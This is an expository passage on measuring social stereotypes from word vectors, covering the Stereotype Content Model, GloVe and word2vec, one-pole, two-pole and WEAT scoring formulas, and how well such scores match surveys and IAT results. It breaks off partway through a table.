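# Language-Model Representations as a Measure of Social Stereotypes

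## Stereotypes, social norms and word vectors

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called vectors, which they learn from large bodies of text. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors. Psychologists usually measure social stereotypes, or how a society views groups such as women, immigrants or the elderly, by asking people. Some researchers instead estimate these views from word vectors, by calculating how similar the vector for a group's name is to the vectors for words such as *friendly* or *intelligent*.

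Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, needed such an estimate to test whether a group's reputation helps to explain how annotators and software label posts about it. They derived it from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from English Wikipedia, rather than from a survey asking Americans how warm and how competent society considers each group. They used two dictionaries, one of 184 words related to warmth and one of 192 related to competence, and averaged each group term's similarity to the words in each dictionary. Among the group terms, *man* had the highest competence score, 0.22, and *elder* the highest warmth score, 0.19. The later analyses used these scores to represent the groups' "normative" stereotypes, meaning the ones that a society shares.

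### Warmth and competence

Definitions of *stereotype* differ on whether a stereotype must be shared. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) quotes a psychological dictionary that defines one as "a set of cognitive generalizations" about the members of a group. *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (Mize and Grigorovicius) refers to "widely shared cognitive representations", which makes agreement part of the definition. The broader sense, a belief or association that links a social group with a trait, role or behaviour, is more useful here because it leaves open how many people agree. A stereotype can be flattering, as in "All women are nurturing", but *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2021) points out that this one can still do harm by dictating a role to people who may not want it.

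The two dictionaries in the GloVe example come from the Stereotype Content Model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out and tested in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They start from the idea that people meeting a stranger want to know what the stranger intends and whether the stranger can carry it out. Warmth is perceived good intent, and competence is perceived ability. Earlier psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as uniform dislike, but Fiske and colleagues expected many groups to score high on one dimension and low on the other.

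In one of their studies, 148 students at the University of Massachusetts used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate groups that pilot participants had named. Six adjectives measured competence (including *capable* and *intelligent*) and six measured warmth (including *friendly* and *trustworthy*). Four of the resulting clusters lie towards the corners of the warmth–competence plane. The table shows the emotions that the model associates with each combination of warmth and competence.

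| Example group | Others in the cluster | Mean competence | Mean warmth | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class people | Christians, students, women | 3.78 | 3.79 | admiration |
| Elderly people | disabled people | 2.28 | 3.73 | pity |
| Rich people | Asians, Jews, professionals | 4.29 | 3.23 | envy |
| Homeless people | poor people, welfare recipients | 1.97 | 2.42 | contempt |

A fifth cluster was in the middle, at 3.16 for competence and 3.14 for warmth, and included Black people, Muslims, gay men and blue-collar workers. An average like this can hide different stereotypes within a group. When Fiske and colleagues split Black people by class in another study, Black professionals were in the competent but cold cluster with rich people, while poor Black people were with welfare recipients at the bottom of both scales. Any measure that uses a single label for each group, such as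 a word vector, can hide the same kind of difference.

The model also predicts that high-status groups will be seen as competent and that groups competing with the rest of society will be seen as cold. Across groups, perceived status correlated with perceived competence at 0.98, and perceived competition with warmth at −0.64. The first correlation is so high that a measure of status alone would rank the groups almost exactly as a measure of perceived competence does, which makes it hard to tell from a ranking which of the two a text-based score has captured.

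### Asking people

Fiske and colleagues used rating scales, the standard instrument. The researcher chooses the traits, each participant rates every group on every trait, and the group's score on each trait is the average across participants. Fiske and colleagues asked participants to rate the groups by "how you think they are viewed by others" rather than by their own opinions, partly because people hesitate to express an unflattering view as their own. Psychologists call this hesitation social desirability bias.

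The older trait checklist method dates from 1933, when Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave Princeton students a list of adjectives and asked them to pick those that fitted each of several ethnic and national groups. Researchers repeated the exercise at Princeton about every twenty years and found that the chosen traits mostly became more favourable and that students agreed less about them. However, a fixed list becomes dated, and participants cannot choose a trait that is missing from it. The early instructions also left it unclear whether students should report their own view or the common one, so changes over the decades could reflect a shift in either.

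Free lists avoid the first of these problems. *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2022) compared open-ended answers with ratings in four studies with 1,470 participants. In one experiment, 400 online workers each saw six groups drawn at random from 43 and wrote six characteristics for each group before rating it. People rate both doctors and nurses as warm and competent, but in free lists they mention warmth more for nurses and competence more for doctors. Ratings measure where people place a group on a given trait, while free lists show whether the trait comes to mind at all. Word vectors reflect what people write, so there is some reason to expect them to behave more like free lists, although researchers usually compare them with ratings.

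The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses reaction times instead of stated opinions to measure associations. A participant sorts words or pictures into categories as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, old faces might share a key with words for incompetence, and in another with words for competence. If the participant is faster in the first round, researchers infer an association between age and incompetence. The result can contradict the participant's answers to a questionnaire. In some studies, participants openly described people with disabilities as incompetent but warm, while indirect tests of this kind indicated low warmth as well as low competence.

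### Belief, knowledge, agreement and prescription

The word "stereotype" is used for four different things, and a measure of one does not necessarily measure the others. For example, a woman may herself believe that old people are kind but incompetent. She may reject this view but know that most people around her hold it, which is a second-order belief (a belief about what others think). Her society may in fact share the view, whatever she thinks of it. Or she may feel that old people *ought* to be kind and undemanding, and resent those who are not.

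Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, used an experiment to separate knowledge of a stereotype from belief in it. Forty white students were told to set aside their own beliefs and list the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, and then filled in a questionnaire on their racial attitudes. The more prejudiced and less prejudiced halves produced much the same lists, and judges who read them could not reliably tell which half a student belonged to. Devine concluded that the two halves knew the stereotype equally well but differed in whether they accepted it. With about twenty people in each half, the test could have missed moderate differences (75 per cent of the less prejudiced students listed *lazy*, against 55 per cent of the others), but the results still show that people can describe a stereotype in detail without holding it. Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Changes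 and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, again measured knowledge and personal belief separately. They found that the content of the stereotype had shifted since earlier research, while its tone had, if anything, become more negative. Participants with egalitarian values varied more in the traits they chose.

Fiske and colleagues measure shared stereotypes by averaging people's reports of society's view. In *‘Society thinks they are cold and/or incompetent, but I do not’*, Kotzur, Veit and colleagues (2020) doubt that this is the right measure and propose averaging personal views instead. In three experiments with 1,648 participants in all, they had people rate groups either from society's perspective or from their own. Ratings from society's perspective were more negative, but only on a dimension where the group already had a poor reputation. If most people privately reject a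 stereotype but assume that their neighbours hold it, the stereotype will look strong when researchers average reports of society's view and weak when they average personal views. A researcher who wants to check a vector score against a shared stereotype therefore has to say which average is the target.

The fourth sense, the prescriptive stereotype, is a belief about how members of a group ought to be. Mize and Grigorovicius use "normative" for theories that deal with such prescriptions, and they note that people who violate these prescriptions face penalties and backlash. In work on word vectors, however, "normative stereotype" usually means the third sense, a stereotype shared across a society, whether or not anyone approves of it or thinks group members have a duty to live up to it. Researchers who use the term this way assume that text records what a society holds in common, and that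 assumption needs its own defence.

### Words as directions in space

A word embedding represents each word as a fixed vector, learned from the contexts in which the word appears rather than from a definition. Training adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. *Doctor* and *surgeon*, for example, end up close together because both occur near *patient* and *hospital*.

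Real embeddings often have 300 numbers per word, but two are enough for a picture. Draw each word as an arrow from the centre of a sheet of graph paper. Suppose, with invented coordinates, that *grandmother* ends at the point (3, 4), *clever* at (5, 0) and *friendly* at (0, 2). *Clever* points due east, *friendly* due north, and *grandmother* north-east, somewhat nearer to *friendly*. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows point the same way:

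cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

For *grandmother* and *friendly*, the formula gives (0 + 8) / (5 × 2) = 0.8, and for *grandmother* and *clever* it gives (15 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The cosine depends only on the arrows' directions, so the longer arrow for *clever* does not increase its cosine. Arrows at a right angle have a cosine of 0, and arrows in opposite directions have a cosine of −1. With 300 numbers, the formula is the same except that its sums have more terms.

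The 0.22 for *man* was the highest competence score of any group term, but it is small on this scale, where it means the angle is not far from 90 degrees. The score has no unit and cannot be converted to a 3 or a 4 on a questionnaire, so it has to be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other groups.

The individual coordinates of a real embedding have no names, so researchers have to find the directions that correspond to warmth and competence. In 2021 Fraser and colleagues did this with seed words, which are chosen to stand for a trait. They averaged the vectors of words such as *friendly* and *trustworthy* to get a warm pole and words such as *cold* and *dishonest* to get the opposite pole, then built a competence axis in the same way. Any word can then be plotted with warmth on one axis and competence on the other. To place a group, they averaged the vectors of words that crowd-workers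 had supplied as stereotypes of it. *Grandfather* fell in the warm and incompetent quadrant, and *manager* in the cold and competent one. Davani and colleagues took the bolder step of using the vector of the group's own name, without asking anyone to describe the group.

Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, also begin by giving each piece of text a vector, called its token embedding. A stack of layers then recomputes these vectors, with each layer using the surrounding words. The results are called hidden states, and *internal representation* covers both these and the token embeddings. Older embeddings give *nurse* the same vector in every sentence, but its hidden state in a large model differs between "the nurse smiled" and "the nurse went on strike", so a researcher must choose a sentence and a layer before measuring anything.

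Researchers can also use such vectors only to measure the content of what people write. In their 2024 comparison, Fraser and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to represent each sentence about a group as 1,024 numbers, which they reduced to six dimensions of stereotype content. They first replaced the group's name with "these people", so that "scientists are smart" and "nurses are smart" would get the same score regardless of what the model associates with scientists or nurses. The practice discussed here instead treats the model's associations with the group's name as the data.

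A language model first learns to predict text. For most chatbots, developers then post-train the model on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and avoids offensive replies. Post-training changes how the model talks about social groups, and it may or may not change the associations in its hidden states to the same degree.

### From a society to a score

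To get from the word *elder* in Wikipedia to a claim about how Americans view old people takes four steps.

1. **From society to text.** What people think must show up in what they write. The 2024 paper by Fraser and colleagues gives reasons to expect this: people pass stereotypes on through language, and a belief that is widely held should be detectable in a large sample. The same paper notes that someone may admit a belief in an anonymous survey and never post it in public. The writers may also be the wrong people, since the authors of an English-language encyclopedia are not a sample of Americans.
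2. **From text to vector.** Training must preserve the associations in the text without adding much of its own. A vector compresses everything that surrounds a word, including how often the word occurs and its other meanings. An *elder* can be an old person or a church official.
3. **From vector to score.** The researcher picks words for the group and for the trait, and a formula to combine them. The resulting number must reflect the link between group and trait more than it reflects those choices.
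4. **From score to norm.** The number must agree with what surveys find, and with the right survey: personal beliefs, second-order beliefs and prescriptions are different targets. Even close agreement would leave open whether the score measures the shared stereotype or something that travels with it, as status travels with perceived competence.

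## How associations in text become a stereotype score

### From counts to vectors

Much of the research on stereotypes in word vectors uses one of two training methods, GloVe or word2vec. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first counts how often each pair of words appears together in a text, within a window of a few words on either side of each word. The counts form a large table with one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Here is a small piece of such a table, with invented counts for two group words.

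| | *kind* | *greedy* | *clever* | *people* | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *grandmothers* (count) | 60 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 10,000 |
| *bankers* (count) | 40 | 120 | 80 | 200 | 40,000 |
| *grandmothers* (share) | 0.60% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.50% | |
| *bankers* (share) | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.20% | 0.50% | |
| Ratio of shares | 6 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1 | |

*Clever* occurs eight times as often near *bankers* as near *grandmothers*, mostly because this text mentions bankers more. Its share of the neighbours of *bankers* is only twice its share of the neighbours of *grandmothers*. *People* has the same share in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish the groups. Pennington and colleagues designed GloVe to reproduce the kind of ratio shown in the last row. In their corpus of six billion words, *solid* had 8.9 times as large a share of the neighbours of *ice* as of *steam*, and *gas* had 0.085 times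 as large a share. The ratios for *water* and *fashion* were close to 1, because water is related to both ice and steam, and fashion to neither.

GloVe gives each word *i* a vector wᵢ and each word *j* a second vector uⱼ for its role as a neighbour. Training adjusts the vectors until, for pairs that occur together,

wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the count from the table. The dot product wᵢ · uⱼ multiplies the matching coordinates of the two vectors and adds up the results. The terms bᵢ and cⱼ are single numbers that absorb how common each word is. If they do this exactly, subtracting the equation for *bankers* from the one for *grandmothers* leaves the logarithm of the ratio in the table:

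(w_grandmothers − w_bankers) · u_kind ≈ log 6 ≈ 1.8

The result is about −2.7 for *greedy* and 0 for *people*. The arrow from *bankers* to *grandmothers* therefore points towards the contexts of *kind* and away from those of *greedy*.

GloVe fits some word pairs more closely than others because it weights each pair by its count. Counts of 100 or more get full weight in training, and a smaller count x gets a weight of (x/100)^¾. *Grandmothers* and *greedy* have a count of 2 and so a weight of about 0.05, which means training hardly penalises vectors that get this pair wrong. GloVe ignores pairs that never occur together, which make up 75 to 95 per cent of a typical table.

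Stereotype scores normally compare w_grandmothers with w_kind, not with u_kind. Two words get similar w vectors when their whole rows are similar. If *grandmothers* and *kind* both often occur near words such as *gently* and *smiled*, their w vectors can be close even if no sentence contains both words. The cosine between them therefore reflects more than how often writers call grandmothers kind.

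Word2vec does not build the table. In the version that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) describe in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, training goes through the text and adjusts each word's vector to predict the words around it better. Choosing among hundreds of thousands of possible neighbours at every step would take too long, so they replaced the prediction with an easier task, which they call negative sampling: telling a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. For a word with vector v and a real neighbour with vector v′, training increases

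log σ(v′ · v) + Σ log σ(−rₖ · v)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over the vectors rₖ of the random words. The first term pulls the word towards its real neighbour and the second pushes it away from the random ones. Words that never occur together therefore do affect each other in word2vec, unlike in GloVe. Mikolov and colleagues also drop most occurrences of very common words. A word that makes up 1 per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences.

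The two methods are closely related. Pennington and colleagues showed that word2vec's total prediction error, without its computational shortcuts, can be written as a sum over the same table of counts the other method uses. The methods differ in how they weight the counts and how they measure error.

### Removing articles to change a score

If the associations come from the text, changing the text should change them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested this with 1.41 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They trained GloVe on the articles and measured how much more strongly science words were associated with male words, relative to female words, than arts words were. They used the effect size of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which runs from −2 to 2 (the formula is below). It averaged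 1.14 over ten training runs, a clear association of science with male words.

Brunet and colleagues estimated how subtracting one article's counts from the table would shift each word's vector, and how the score would shift as a result. Retraining without each article in turn would have taken more than a million runs. They checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining five times for each set. When they removed the 1,000 articles estimated to raise the score most, 0.07 per cent of the total, the score changed sign and science moved to the female side. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference in any of six attempts. The vectors still solved word analogies about as well as before, so they had not become worse in general.

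Brunet and colleagues selected the articles using GloVe, but removing the top 10,000 also reduced the effect size in word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. Most of the influential articles were unsurprising. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of almost exclusively male new members of an academy of sciences raised the score, while an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy lowered it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which is consistent with how vectors reflect shared contexts.

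Brunet and colleagues changed only the text, and the score changed, which is stronger evidence that text affects the vectors than a correlation would be. But changing fewer than one article in a thousand can reverse the score, so it is not a steady average of what a newspaper's writers think. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*. These were the rarest words in their respective lists, and word frequency is itself a source of error.

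Training also affects the score. Brunet and colleagues computed WEAT scores for 2,000 randomly generated collections of words, both from the GloVe vectors and directly from the table of counts after adjusting it for how common each word is. The two sets of scores shared about 73 per cent of their variation, while GloVe and word2vec scores shared about 80 per cent. Most of a score comes from the counts, but two researchers can still get different results from the same text.

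### What writers leave out

The counts reflect what people thought worth writing down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared word frequencies in about a trillion words of web text with common knowledge about the world. *Murdered* occurred 2,843,529 times, *breathed* 725,034 times and *blinked* 390,692 times. The phrase "was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time". They call this gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them *reporting bias*.

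They explain it partly with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow, because the listener would assume yellow anyway. People also write about what they find interesting or important, and what counts as interesting depends on the genre, so a sports page and an encyclopedia leave out different things.

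Gordon and Van Durme studied facts, but stereotypes are beliefs, and text could in principle reflect people's beliefs accurately even where it misrepresents the world. Their examples suggest that text often misrepresents both. It mentions murder more often than breathing, though nobody believes that people murder more often than they breathe. Text can either overstate or understate a stereotype.

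Writers may leave a stereotype unstated when everyone takes it for granted. If readers assume that a nurse is a woman, writers have a reason to specify "male nurse" but little reason to write "female nurse", which could bring *nurse* closer to *male*. The assumption may still show elsewhere in the sentence, such as when the writer calls the nurse *she*. Gordon and Van Durme point out that text often conveys expected information indirectly. For example, "Both my legs hurt" reveals that people normally have two legs. Pronouns can provide this kind of indirect evidence for gender scores. English pronouns don't indicate warmth, so warmth scores depend more on what writers choose to mention.

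Rare and dramatic events appear in text more often than their frequency would suggest. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but one collection of web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Similarly, if a group makes the news because a few of its members commit violence, its name will often appear near words for violence, whatever readers believe about the other members. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2017) found that words for Islam moved closer to words for terrorism in the *New York Times* after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Attitudes may well have changed too, but the news coverage alone could have produced this result.

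Counting neighbours also ignores what the sentence means. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?*, give the example of a sentence denying that a rose is beautiful. The sentence still adds to the count for *rose* and *beautiful* because the two words appear together. An article that argues against a stereotype can therefore strengthen it in the vectors.

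### One pole or two

Once the vectors exist, the researcher has to turn them into a number. For a group word g and a list of trait words t, the simplest formula is the one that Davani and colleagues used with their two dictionaries:

one-pole score(g) = mean of cos(g, t) over all t in the list

This method assumes that every word in the list describes the high end of the trait. If a warmth list included *hostile*, a group's closeness to that word would raise its warmth score. The method also assumes that groups differ in their closeness to warm words only because people see them as more or less warm.

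The two-pole score drops the second assumption by adding a list of opposite words and subtracting:

two-pole score(g) = mean of cos(g, warm words) − mean of cos(g, cold words)

The choice can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Mean cosine to warm words | Mean cosine to cold words | One-pole score | Two-pole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

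A is warmer than B by the one-pole score but less warm by the two-pole score, because A is close to both lists. *Warm* and *cold* words both describe people's character and fit into sentences such as "her neighbours found her ...", so their vectors are partly similar. A group whose character writers often discuss will therefore be close to both.

A little arithmetic separates the two influences. The average of a group's two cosines is its closeness to character words in general, and half their difference is its lean towards the warm side. For A these are 0.275 and 0.025, and for B they are 0.125 and 0.075. The one-pole score is their sum:

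A: 0.275 + 0.025 = 0.30

B: 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.20

A scores higher only because of the first term, which does not depend on whether writers describe the group as warm or cold. The two-pole score cancels that term and doubles the second.

The two-pole score is usually the better choice for comparing which group seems warmer, but it loses information. A third group with cosines of 0.05 to the warm words and 0.00 to the cold ones would get the same 0.05 as A, although A's text is full of remarks about character and the third group's text has hardly any. That difference matters to anyone who wants to know how readily people think of warmth at all, which is closer to what free lists measure. The two-pole score also depends on the cold list being a fair opposite of the warm list. If the cold words are rarer, more formal or more often about weather, those differences also affect the score.

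### Projection on a semantic axis

A semantic axis, such as the warmth axis that Fraser and colleagues built in 2021, does the subtraction before the comparison. If d is the average warm vector minus the average cold vector, a group's score is its position along d:

projection(g) = (g · d) / length of d

This method gives the same ranking as the two-pole score if all the vectors have length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine, so g · d is the mean cosine to the warm words minus the mean cosine to the cold words. Dividing by the length of d only changes the scale. If d has length 0.5, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.30. If the researcher does not first rescale the vectors to length 1, the two methods can give different rankings, because words with longer vectors have more influence on the axis.

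Brunet and colleagues checked their experiment by building an axis from male and female words and projecting the science and arts words onto it. Removing the selected articles moved these words along the axis in the expected directions, so their result did not depend on the WEAT formula.

The axis relies on the assumption that a difference in meaning corresponds to the same direction everywhere in the space. Word analogies partly support this. In good embeddings, *king* minus *queen* is close to *man* minus *woman*, and the best GloVe vectors of Pennington and colleagues solved 75 per cent of 19,544 analogy problems. But those problems are mostly about people, places and grammar, and do not test whether the direction from cold to warm is the same for nurses as for generals.

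### Comparing two groups

Garg and colleagues score two groups against each other, using distances instead of angles. They scale each word vector to length 1 and average the vectors that stand for each group, such as twenty common Asian surnames. For a list M of traits or occupations they then calculate

relative norm distance = Σ (distance from m to group 1 − distance from m to group 2), over all m in M

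A positive result means that the words in M are closer to group 2.

Distance and cosine are nearly interchangeable here. Between two vectors of length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos), so a larger cosine always means a shorter distance. Garg and colleagues compared their formula with a cosine version in eight settings and found correlations between 0.973 and 0.999. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, also got almost the same WEAT results with either measure. But an average of several different vectors is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter as the words become less alike. Unless the researcher rescales the averages, the result also depends on how alike the words for each group are.

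The number of poles matters more than the choice between distance and cosine. If M contains only warm words, the relative norm distance ranks A and B in the same order as the one-pole score. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to a distance of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.20 to a distance of 1.26, so A is still closer to warmth. Subtracting one group from the other does not cancel A's general closeness to character words, because B is not equally close to them. The formula works best when the two groups occur in similar kinds of text, as *he* and *she* mostly do.

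### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT compares two groups and uses two poles. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on the IAT, with cosines in place of reaction times. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, for example European American and African American first names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, for example pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w first gets a two-pole score:

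s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size is the difference between the averages of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation across all the target words:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Suppose X contains two names with scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and Y contains two names with scores of −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.12 and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.063, so the effect size is 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.9. It measures the difference between the averages relative to the spread of the scores, so it can be large even when the differences in cosine are very small.

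Caliskan-Islam and colleagues add a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the result. The test pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and calculates how often the difference between the sets exceeds the real one. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that this step is needed because a large effect size may only be an artefact of how the vectors lie in the space. With eight names in each set there are 12,870 possible splits, but the example with four names in total has only six, so even its most extreme result would come up by chance one time in six. A large effect size therefore does not guarantee a significant result, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also points out.

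A non-significant result does not show that the stereotype is absent. According to *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024), WEAT can confirm a stereotype that the researcher already suspected but cannot rule one out. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that WEAT also systematically overestimates bias.

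The results also vary with the training method. Lauscher and Glavaš trained several kinds of vectors on the same English Wikipedia and ran the same tests on each. In all of them, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words. For European American and African American names, however, GloVe gave an effect size of 1.16 in favour of the European American names, while CBOW, a form of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours, gave −0.28, which was not significant. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found significant effects in all their tests with both GloVe and word2vec, but their vectors were trained on larger collections of web pages and news. A WEAT score from one set of vectors is weak evidence about the training text until another training method produces a similar score.

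The score also depends on which words stand for a group. WEAT often uses first names, while other scores use a label such as *elder*. Wang and colleagues analysed the sentiment of sentences rather than vectors. In English Wikipedia, they found that sentences with a group label were more favourable to African Americans, while sentences with typical first names were more favourable to European Americans. They interpret the first result as explicit bias and the second as implicit bias, and they argue that WEAT mixes the two. This interpretation is open to doubt, since the people with those names in an encyclopedia may differ in many ways besides race, but the reversal is still a reason not to treat names and labels as equivalent.

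Like the IAT, WEAT reports an effect size and a p-value, but their meanings differ between the two tests. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a WEAT effect size of 1.81 for the association of male names with careers and female names with family, while an IAT with 38,797 participants had given 0.72. The IAT figure depends on how much people's reaction times vary, and the WEAT figure on how much the scores of sixteen names vary, so the difference does not mean that the web is more than twice as biased as the participants. A low p-value in WEAT suggests that the result would hold for other names of the same kind, but does not indicate whether it would hold for other people.

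Caliskan-Islam and colleagues liken a word vector to an average over everyone who contributed to the text, which cannot show how the contributors differ. The other scores have the same limitation because they use the same vectors. The counts can look the same whether every writer slightly associates old people with incompetence or a minority does so strongly and the rest not at all. Only in the first case would the writers share a stereotype.

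## How well word-vector scores match surveyed stereotypes

A stereotype score can replace a survey only if the two agree. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers compared scores from word2vec, GloVe and similar vectors with reaction times, questionnaires, employment statistics and readers' impressions. Agreement ranged from very close to almost absent, and it depended more on the groups and traits studied than on the formula used to calculate the scores.

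Most of these studies report a correlation between the scores and the survey averages. The correlation is 1 if the scores plotted against the averages fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. Some studies report its square, r², the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.7 is an r² of 0.49, so the same result looks weaker when reported as r².

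### Direction and size

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) compared WEAT scores with eight IAT results in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published version of the work that introduced WEAT. They took their word lists from the original psychological studies and used GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text.

| Comparison | IAT participants | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size |
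|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments or weapons, pleasant or unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American or African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male or female names, career or family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths or arts, male or female words | 28,000 | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science or arts, male or female words | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 |
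| Mental or physical disease, temporary or permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young or old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All eight scores have the same direction as the human results. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of all eight matching would be 1 in 256, so the vectors contain something related to people's associations.

However, these directions were fairly easy to get right. The tests came from published studies that had already found clear associations, and a measure that could only distinguish pleasant words from unpleasant ones would probably pass the first two. A researcher scoring forty social groups needs to rank them by how warm people think they are, including groups that are close together, and eight correct directions do not show that the scores can do this. A correlation across many groups is a harder test, because it falls when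 the scores put groups in the wrong order or exaggerate some differences and shrink others.

The two columns of effect sizes in the table are only weakly correlated (about −0.14), but eight tests are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the two kinds of effect size are not directly comparable. The table is therefore not enough to determine whether a larger WEAT score means a stronger human association.

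*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) compared WEAT scores with average results from 95 IATs. The IATs came from Project Implicit, a research website where volunteers take such tests, and had about 200,000 complete responses. Each IAT compared how positively people respond to two things, such as dogs and cats, or gay people and straight people. Bhatia and Walasek left out WEAT's division by the standard deviation because it hides differences in effect size between tests. The r² was 0.13, a correlation of about 0.36.

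Bhatia and Walasek doubled this r² with a method they call the Valence Estimation Model. They took 13,915 common words that people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant and fitted a regression that predicts a word's rating from its vector. They then applied the regression to the vectors of the things in each IAT, and its predictions had an r² of 0.26 with the IAT results. About half of the improvement came from using more words, since WEAT reached 0.20 when they gave it the whole list split into a pleasant and an unpleasant half.

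The match was much better for IATs that showed participants words (r² 0.55) than for those that showed pictures (0.12). For the pictures, Bhatia and Walasek had to choose words or phrases to look up, and this choice can affect even the direction of a score. Their model wrongly predicted that people would favour Pepsi over Coke, probably because *coke* is also a drug and a fuel. It also predicted a preference for old people over young people, the opposite of what participants showed. Caliskan and colleagues had got the direction right for age using first names. Bhatia and Walasek instead used the phrases "old people" and "young people", which they suspect were too rare to have reliable vectors.

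The Project Implicit data also included eleven questionnaire measures of what participants thought of each pair. These matched the vectors less well than the IAT results did, and only three had a significant relationship after correction for the eleven tests. The best match (r² 0.13) was with participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes. This supports the idea that vectors reflect what people think others believe more than what they believe themselves, but only weakly, because a similar question about how other people evaluate the pair was not among the three.

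The vectors also contained information that the questionnaires did not. Participants' stated preferences alone predicted the IAT results with an r² of 0.24, and adding the vector predictions raised it to 0.41. The extra information helps predict reaction times, but it means the vectors partly measure something other than what questionnaires measure, so replacing a questionnaire with them calls for caution.

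### Stereotype or fact

*Nurse* may be close to female words because people think of nursing as women's work, or because most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores of 50 occupations with the percentage of women working in each in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. This is one of the highest figures in the field, but it measures agreement with employment statistics, so it cannot show whether the vectors also contain people's false beliefs about who does which job.

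Garg and colleagues tested whether the vector scores were more closely related to people's stereotypes or to actual employment. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. In the 2017 preprint, these ratings had an r² of 0.66 with the gender scores from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and women's actual share of each occupation had an r² of 0.41. Garg and colleagues then put both into one regression, which measures how each relates to the vector scores while holding the other constant. The ratings remained strongly associated with the scores, but the employment shares were no longer significantly associated with them.

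The version that Garg and colleagues published in 2018 has slightly different figures (0.655 and 0.452) and leaves out the joint regression. It relies on a second analysis, which tests whether the vectors reflect more than employment. If they reflected only employment, two occupations with the same share of women would get the same score, even if people thought of one as a woman's job and the other as a man's. Garg and colleagues calculated how far each occupation's vector score was from the score its employment share would predict, and did the same for the crowd ratings. The two sets of differences correlated at 0.81, so when the vectors scored an occupation as more female than its employment share predicted, people usually did too.

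This is good evidence that the scores contain stereotypes as well as facts, at least for gender and work. But part of the agreement could come from the way Garg and colleagues matched census categories to single words by hand. If a category is broader than its word, its percentage will be wrong for the job the raters and writers had in mind, and the two sets of differences will agree for that reason alone. The raters' beliefs also partly follow employment, so the regression cannot cleanly separate the factual part of a score from the stereotyped part.

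The published version includes several other comparisons, and most of them are much weaker.

| Benchmark | r² | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings of occupations as male or female | 0.655 | 0.81 |
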